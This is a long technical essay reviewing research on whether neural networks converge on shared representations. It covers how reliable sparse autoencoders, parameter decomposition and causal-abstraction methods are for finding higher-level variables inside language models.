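Some of the measured similarity is an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that some measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions. Reporting only the best pair of layers also favours deep networks, which have more pairs to compare. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 scores will usually be well above average even if none of the similarity is real.

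Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the highest score each time, and counted only similarity above the level that chance would rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of the overall arrangement of points, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

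Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so convergence on a global arrangement remains possible.

With only 1,024 pictures, the closest match may also not be very close, so two networks can agree on it because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures and captions. The agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure could still detect agreement there.

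With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the first car's caption with one about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable. The score stays steady if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. They add that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection, so even the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is fairly coarse.

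Better descriptions closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write captions of up to 500 words, but alignment stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, image–text agreement was 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models. They also tested 55 language models. When they measured ability by reasoning benchmarks, recent models didn't continue the trend towards higher alignment.

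*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) traces the missing trend to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful captions written by people. It was still 0.59 with the careful captions cut to a tenth of their length, so caption length doesn't explain the difference. Alignment didn't significantly predict scores on a mathematics test, which suggests the models share knowledge of what things are like more than an ability to reason.

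With good captions, the best image–text scores were above 0.3. These were higher than the scores for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match images with text, but lower than the scores of about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. However, Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their results could reflect agreement on broad categories alone.

None of these scores directly tests Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. The theorem allows Bob to recode Alice's variable in any way that keeps the information, and a recoding can put neighbours far apart. Two networks could therefore have a natural latent in common and still score close to zero. A high score wouldn't identify a shared variable either. (Sparse autoencoders, which try to rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features, can disagree even about a single network.)

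### Orbits without Newton

Two learners can also make the same predictions for different reasons. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), even for solar systems it had never seen.

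They then tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression found the correct law every time.

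Vafa and colleagues also used a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. They invented many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, trained the network briefly on each, and examined how it extended the answers to new cases. A network that has learned the state should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state, and usually differently when they don't.

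They applied this probe to the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board. A transformer trained on millions of games nearly always chose legal moves. But it scored 0.703 on treating different move sequences that lead to the same board alike, while an untrained transformer scored 0.708. On telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the untrained one scored 0.843. The trained networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. This grouping is enough to choose a legal move now, but it isn't closed, because two boards in the same group can allow different moves later.

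The planetary result is weaker evidence than it looks. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the network represented space poorly. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which left its distances too inaccurate for calculating forces.

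Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They found that the same kind of network can learn different descriptions of the same orbits, depending on how much of the past its input covers. The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when its input covered a long stretch of an orbit, but learned to represent Newtonian forces when its input held only the last few positions.

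These descriptions differ less than they seem to, however. If we know the sun's mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its elliptical orbit and where it is on that orbit, and vice versa. Each description can be translated into the other, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

Using force as the target is also a problem. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A heavy planet makes its sun wobble, but Jupiter moves ours by only about a third of a bin's width. The network received only positions, so it could hardly have inferred the masses, which the comparison model was given. I suspect this explains some of the strange formulas, though it can't explain the Othello results.

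A fairer test would ask for a quantity that the network could calculate from its input, such as acceleration, and give the comparison model the same input. It would also include cases where the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets, so an ellipse was always an accurate forecast. If another planet sometimes passed close by, a network that only continued ellipses would predict the orbit incorrectly, while one that calculated forces could still get it right.

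### Why might learners agree?

The agreement between networks could come from the structure of the world, as Wentworth's hypothesis implies, but it could also come from their training data, their design or the labels people provide. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of their observations, and warns that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations. For example, if most photographs of cows show grass and most stories about cows mention it, a vision model and a language model will both associate the two, even though a cow can stand on sand.

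Similar design explains some of the similarity between language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and only 0.612 between trained ones, so training made them less alike. But untrained networks may be similar simply because each roughly preserves the resemblances between its inputs. Preserving those resemblances can't explain the agreement between vision and language models, because vision models take pixels as input and language models take words.

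Labels and captions also affect alignment. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which learns from captions, aligned better with language models than other vision models, and that its alignment fell after further training to sort pictures into categories. But vision models trained without labels or captions also align with language models, so labels and captions can't fully explain the alignment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the network, so the data used for the comparison matter too.

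One small experiment begins to separate these causes. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, trained networks with different fixed settings to predict chaotic systems. They measured how far the quality of each network's representation still depended on those settings, on a scale where 1 means no detectable dependence. The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training. When they scrambled the targets, so that there was no sequence to learn, it still rose to about 0.85. A good part of the convergence therefore had nothing to do with the structure of the task. (The measure compares how well the networks represent a system, so two networks could get the same result with quite different representations.)

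A fuller experiment would use simulated worlds, where researchers can change one thing at a time. They could build several worlds with similar objects but different laws, and train networks of different designs on separate sets of recordings from different sensors. They would also have to give each set different accidental associations, such as cows on grass in one and cows on sand in another. The table shows how they could interpret the results.

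| What two networks share | What differs | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| the world | recordings, sensors, design and labels | high agreement would support the structure of the world |
| the world and the recordings | design and labels | agreement above the first row would support shared data |
| the design | world, recordings and labels | high agreement would support shared architecture |
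| the world and the labels | recordings, sensors and design | agreement above the first row would support shared labels |

The researchers would need to correct the scores for chance, use large sets of examples, and test whether they can translate one network's variables into another's.

Nobody has done this with large models, and existing models are poor substitutes because nearly all of them learn from things people chose to write about or photograph. Even a vision model trained without labels learns from pictures that someone took of a face or a dog rather than the gravel beside it. So the present evidence can't show that a learner with quite different interests would find the same variables.

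## What structure do automated methods find inside neural networks?

A trained neural network is a complex system whose microstate we can know exactly. A researcher can copy every number in it, rerun it on the same input, and change any part of it, whereas nobody can record every neuron in a human brain. If a search for the network's higher-level variables fails, the cause is not poor measurement.

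Activations are the numbers that a network's units compute while it processes an input. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, each layer outputs 768 of them for every token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers want to describe these numbers in terms of features, such as "this text is about rugby". Single units make poor features because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations and stores more features than it has units. For example, two units can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, if only one feature is active at a time.

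### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few active features from a long list, known as a dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. For activations x, an encoder calculates how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder uses these strengths, f, to rebuild the activations as x̂:

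f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training on a large amount of text adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises having many active features, and S(f) is often the sum of their strengths. A popular variant, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token. The user chooses the layer, the dictionary size, and either λ or k, but doesn't specify any features.

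This criterion can favour features that the network doesn't use. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that stores three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six features could have one for each colour and shape, so a blue square would activate two features. A dictionary of nine could have one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. If all feature directions have length 1 and colours are at right angles to shapes, the two separate features have a total strength of 2, while the combined feature has a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty on total strength selects the combined feature.

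A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use a language model to label them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The label's score is the fraction of passages the second copy classifies correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

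This automates a step that a person would otherwise do. But the score only measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active, not whether the network uses the feature. The labels also come from a model trained on human writing, so a feature that is important to the network's computation but has no short description in English will get a low score.

### Do different searches find the same features?

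Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of parts that can't be divided further. To test for this, they trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Adding some features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionaries had missed something. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the dictionary of 768.

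Some features in the larger dictionaries looked like combinations of several features from a smaller one, so the larger dictionaries weren't simply more complete. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features, to break them into parts. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

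Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose, and they recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand.

The results can also change when only the search's random starting point changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features from two runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other run. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30 per cent. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two runs shared 42 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

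Some of the unshared features had excellent labels. One run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in another run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. So a feature can have a clear label and still not turn up in a second search.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that much better agreement is possible. They matched features in a similar way and found an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders trained on a language model. This doesn't contradict the 30 per cent, because 0.80 is an average similarity, not a share of features. If 60 per cent of the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also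 be 0.80.

Song and colleagues also use a theorem about when only one dictionary can fit the data, apart from the order and scale of its features. Every example must have at most k active features, the reconstruction must be perfect, and different combinations of k features must always give different activations. The data must also be varied enough. The theorem guarantees a unique answer for a certain set of

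k × (number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary)²

examples. For 16 features with three active, that is 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 in a simulation of that size, and their TopK autoencoders still recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, so far fewer can be enough. But for 16,384 features with 64 active, the formula gives about 10³⁶³, and real autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly. The theorem explains why agreement is possible but can't guarantee it for a language model.

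Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, identical except for their random starting points, on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This share is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionary was smaller and the test compared only decoder vectors. Many features were stable, meaning they nearly always reappeared, while a smaller, unstable group almost never did. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable features were more likely to mention fragments of words.

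The unstable features from different runs lay in similar parts of the space, so they weren't just noise. Suppose a network stores a city's position on a map. One run might find a feature for north and another for east, while a second run finds north-east and south-east. None of the four features appears in both runs, but both runs have found the same plane. The unstable features could plausibly have arisen this way, but by one measure they spanned about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so some of the overlap would occur by chance.

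Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often, and these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries. Keeping only the features that recur across many runs is a sensible way to remove those that appear by chance. It would not remove the feature for blue squares, though, because the penalty favours that feature in every run.

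### What do features from random networks look like?

A method for finding what a network has learned should give a different result for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the features. For the larger models, the labels for the randomized networks often scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

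This makes sense if the features come from the text. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by replacing each token's input with fresh random noise, and the scores fell to about chance.

The features did differ between random and trained networks. Those in random networks usually responded to one token or a handful, even in the last layers, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier chess study in which trained networks gave clearly better features than random ones. So training does create structure that a search can find, but a good average label score doesn't show that the search has found it.

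Korznikov and colleagues ran a more direct test, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. On average 20 features were active at once, and some features were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while another type recovered only three of the 3,200 features even though it reconstructed the activations fairly well.

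They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding parts of the autoencoder at random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version's labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. It also matched the fully trained autoencoder at causal editing, where researchers change a fact in the model's activations, such as which country Paris is in, and check that other facts about Paris stay the same.

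I think this version is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it can still learn a lot. When the directions could not move at all, causal editing scores were only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training, and reconstruction was much worse. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, which seems right.

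### Splitting up the parameters

Some researchers try to divide a network's parameters into mechanisms, because the parameters determine what the network does on every input, while activations show only what it computes on a particular one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines these mechanisms using a version of minimum description length. They must add up to the original parameters, each should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any one input.

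Take a tiny network that turns two numbers (x, y) into (2x, 3y). Its parameters are a matrix, which we can split in many ways:

| Inputs the network receives | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| (a, 0) and (0, a) | (x, y) → (2x, 0) | (x, y) → (0, 3y) |
| (a, a) and (a, −a) | (x, y) → (x + y, 1.5x + 1.5y) | (x, y) → (x − y, 1.5y − 1.5x) |

In both rows, the components add up to the original network, and each input needs only one of them. If we used the first row's components on the second row's inputs, every input would need both components. The best split therefore depends on the data as well as the network, so whoever chooses the data helps decide what counts as a mechanism.

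The original method scales poorly because every component is as large as the whole network. For a network with 100 million parameters, a thousand components would contain 100 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller pieces, which researchers can later group into full components. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the newer method also learns how important each piece is for a given input, whereas the original kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies an adversarial version of the method to language models.

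These methods avoid one weakness of sparse autoencoders, because their components must reproduce what the network does, not just its activations at one layer. But the methods still rely on a particular definition of simplicity.

### Belief states in a transformer

Researchers can check a method more thoroughly if they know what the network should have learned. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, in which an observer sees symbols but not the states that produce them. An ideal observer who knows the process would keep a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol. This list is called a belief state. Two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same forecast, so they belong to the same causal state.

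We can see how this works in the record of whether the pump is in state 1, which has infinitely many causal states. After the pump leaves state 1, an observer who knows the transition probabilities would have these beliefs:

| Steps since state 1 | Probability of state 2 | Probability of state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The forecast keeps changing because state 3, from which a return to state 1 is more likely, gains probability at every step. We can draw each belief as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Here the points move along one side of the triangle and approach a limit where state 2 has a probability of 0.41. One of the processes that Shai and colleagues used also has three hidden states, but its beliefs form a fractal. The researchers found a linear map from the transformer's activations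 to the triangle that closely reproduced the fractal.

They also used a process in which different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but not for later ones. They trained the network only to predict the next symbol, but its activations still distinguished these beliefs. By contrast, the Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested often missed such distinctions.

This is good evidence that training can produce the variables that theory predicts. It doesn't show that an unsupervised search would find them, because the researchers already knew the hidden process and used its belief states to fit the map. They couldn't fit a map this way for ordinary English, because nobody has a list of the hidden states behind it.

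In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) showed that a transformer's first layer can only partly carry out the ideal belief update, because it processes earlier symbols in parallel, and they predicted the resulting geometry of its representations. In *Transformers Learn Factored Representations*, Shai and colleagues (2026) studied data produced by several processes at once. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them together needs 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. The transformers learned the separate beliefs. Early in training, they favoured separate beliefs even when the processes weren't quite independent and treating them separately made the predictions worse.

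### A "global workspace" in Claude

In Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched for activations that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model.

For a given layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations, h, would affect the activations in the final layer, both for the same token and for later ones. They averaged this over many positions in a thousand prompts:

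J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h]

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Because J is averaged over contexts, each direction captures a general disposition to produce a word rather than the effect of a single context. Gurnee and colleagues then describe an activation as a combination of a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. They call the set of possible combinations the J-space, which accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

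Each direction already has a word attached, so nobody has to label it. But this also means the basic method can't find a concept that takes more than one token to express.

The researchers next tested whether these directions affect what the model says. When they asked it to think of a sport, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-space just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's full representation of each of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, with only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside parts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside parts. Swapping the outside parts had no effect on the answers when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed.

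This last result resembles a test of closure for one kind of output. Once we know what is in the J-space, the rest of a concept's representation adds almost no information about whether the model will report that concept. The J-space isn't closed in general, since the model can still write fluently and understand its input when researchers suppress the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link with speech was inevitable, because they chose the directions for their effect on words. Their other experiments are more surprising. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-space. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. Suppressing the J-space also made complex reasoning harder for the model.

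The name "global workspace" is an interpretation. It comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a space they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has similar functions. They don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture, which relies on signals that loop back, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. The results of the swaps don't depend on the comparison with the brain.

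Anthropic says in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it invited outside experts to comment on the report. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop global workspace theory. They wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), during several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. This probably improved the report, but it also means the commentary wasn't a fully independent check.

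### What would count as emergence in a network?

Krakauer and colleagues say that anyone claiming emergence must at least show a coarse-graining that gives a shorter description of the system and still predicts what it does. They complain that researchers often call a language model's ability emergent just because it appears suddenly or because nobody trained for it.

One example is adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The improvement may look sudden because of how the sums are scored. If each answer has three digits and a model's errors on them are independent, these figures correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the digits right, which is a steadier improvement. Either way, a jump in the scores doesn't show that anything inside the network has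 become easier to describe.

Krakauer and colleagues also point out that the molecules of a gas are alike and follow simple rules, whereas training adjusts each of a network's parameters individually to fit a complicated world. A network could therefore store a vast number of separate facts and tricks without having any useful macrovariables. They take claims about internal models of the world more seriously, such as the claim that a transformer trained on Othello represents the board. But they note that the transformer may have learned a large collection of rules of thumb, and that there was only weak evidence that it used its representation of the board to choose moves.

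Sparse autoencoders meet the first half of the condition. Suppose we record each of GPT-2 small's 768 activations to a precision of 8 bits, which takes 6,144 bits. If we use 64 active features from a dictionary of 16,384 instead, we need about 600 bits to identify them and 512 bits for their strengths, or roughly 1,100 bits in total. (This leaves out the dictionary itself, which we need to store only once, and the description is only approximate.)

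Predicting what the model will do next from its features alone is harder. Researchers usually convert the features back into activations and run the rest of the original network. The features then describe the model's present state, but the prediction still depends on the network's own parameters. For the transformers trained on hidden Markov processes, we can update the belief state and forecast the next symbol without running the network. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for a production language model's general behaviour.

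## Does a neural network have one correct higher-level description?

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for variables in a network's activations. They can also start with a simple algorithm and test whether the network implements it. Suppose a network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. We might suspect that it adds x and y first and then adds z. Every order of addition gives the same total, so we can't test this from the outputs alone and have to change something inside the network.

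### Swapping a value between two inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network of this kind. Suppose one layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and the output is h₁ + h₂. We suspect that h₁ holds x + y and h₂ holds z.

1. We run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 9), and record h₁.
2. We run it again on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace h₁ with the recorded value.
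3. We make the same change to the algorithm. Its value for x + y is 9 on the source input, so with z = 3 from the base input it outputs 12.

The network passes if it also outputs 12. If h₁ really held x and h₂ held y + z, the network would output 4 + 5 = 9 and fail. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

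An older method, probing, trains a small program to read x + y from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the rest of the network never uses that information, whereas a swap succeeds only if it changes the output in the right way.

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one in which matching interventions have matching effects. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave an early definition. It uses a map τ from the states of the detailed model X to those of the simpler model Y, and a map ω from interventions on X to interventions on Y. For every allowed intervention i, it requires

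P(τ(X) | i) = P(Y | ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. This condition resembles the square that Atay and colleagues use to define closure, but adds interventions.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern criticised this definition in 2019 and proposed stricter ones. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network. In a constructive abstraction, the algorithm's variables also correspond to non-overlapping sets of neurons. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that one can build a constructive abstraction with three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that make no difference to the simpler model.

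Networks often spread several variables over the same neurons, so Geiger and colleagues also allow distributed interventions. A reversible function, the alignment map, first converts the activations into new coordinates. The researcher then swaps one or more coordinates and converts the result back into activations. In distributed alignment search, the researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets, and a program trains the map until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

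Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It tests five hypotheses about each layer: the network has added nothing yet, one of the three pairs, or all three numbers. A single hypothesis may be only partly faithful to the network, so the paper combines several.

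### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers have long argued about whether tests like this can fail. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton might go through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's surroundings constantly affect it, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. If we call its states at four successive moments r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, and define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. We could match it to any other sequence in the same way. In 1990 John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If Putnam's argument is right and running the right program is enough for having a mind, it is hard to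 deny that the rock has a mind.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's construction covers only what the rock actually did. An implementation must also meet counterfactual requirements. The system would still have moved to B if it had been in a different physical state belonging to A, and it would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. Chalmers concedes that this alone is too weak for automata without inputs, because any system with a reliable clock and a dial can implement them. He therefore considers automata whose states have several components, and requires a separate part of the system for each component. Few physical systems meet these conditions for any given complex automaton. Beckers and Halpern's conditions also require separate parts and correct results under interventions.

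Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, meaning the states the automaton actually goes through. Whether that is enough for a mind is a separate question. Bishop's claim gives researchers studying a neural network a reason not to rely on recordings of a few runs. They can easily check the counterfactuals by running the network again with different values.

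Counterfactuals don't guarantee a unique answer, though. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that accounts like Chalmers's still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. For example, suppose a device with three voltage levels outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only "high" as 1, the device computes AND, because its output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. If we count "medium" as 1 too, it computes OR, because its output is 1 exactly when at least one input is 1. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input.

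### When the map does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, revive Putnam's problem for neural networks. They prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
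- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works through the network layer by layer. Since every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable, and put the result in one coordinate. It stores earlier variables in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map can convert the new coordinates back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, while the network supplies a way to produce every output and a distinct label for every input, much as Putnam's rock supplied a distinct label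 for every moment.

Our first network fails the second condition, so we can rule out the algorithm that adds x and z first. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same activations, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 3, but x + z is 4 for one and 5 for the other, so no map could recover x + z from the activations. Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks usually keep more information about their inputs. They prove that transformers with random parameters almost surely satisfy the second condition, ignoring rounding. The theorem covers only interventions that can be produced by swapping activations between inputs, but researchers normally use those.

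Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about which maps exist doesn't establish whether training can find them. One experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA, which is the order in this example.

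Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was 100 per cent accurate even for models with random parameters. It was less accurate for the two smallest models after full training, perhaps because their activations had become less varied. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training.

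These results go beyond the theorem, because the random models and the two smallest trained ones don't solve the task. They can't be running an algorithm that solves it, so the correct answers after a swap must have come from the map. Memorised examples can't explain those answers, since Sutter and colleagues scored the map on sentences held back from training. But the map failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences.

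In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and answered "yes" if both pairs matched or neither did. A linear map found the variables for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" in the first two layers, but did much worse in the third. A flexible map did almost perfectly in all three, and reached over 80 per cent even on a random network. But an algorithm that begins by copying the first vector scored about 50 per cent with every type of map, even flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small, because the vector does seem to be encoded in the activations.

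### Linear maps are an assumption too

Most researchers already use linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. With a linear map, accuracy for the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and was nearly perfect only after full training. We would expect this if training had created the variable and the map had only located it.

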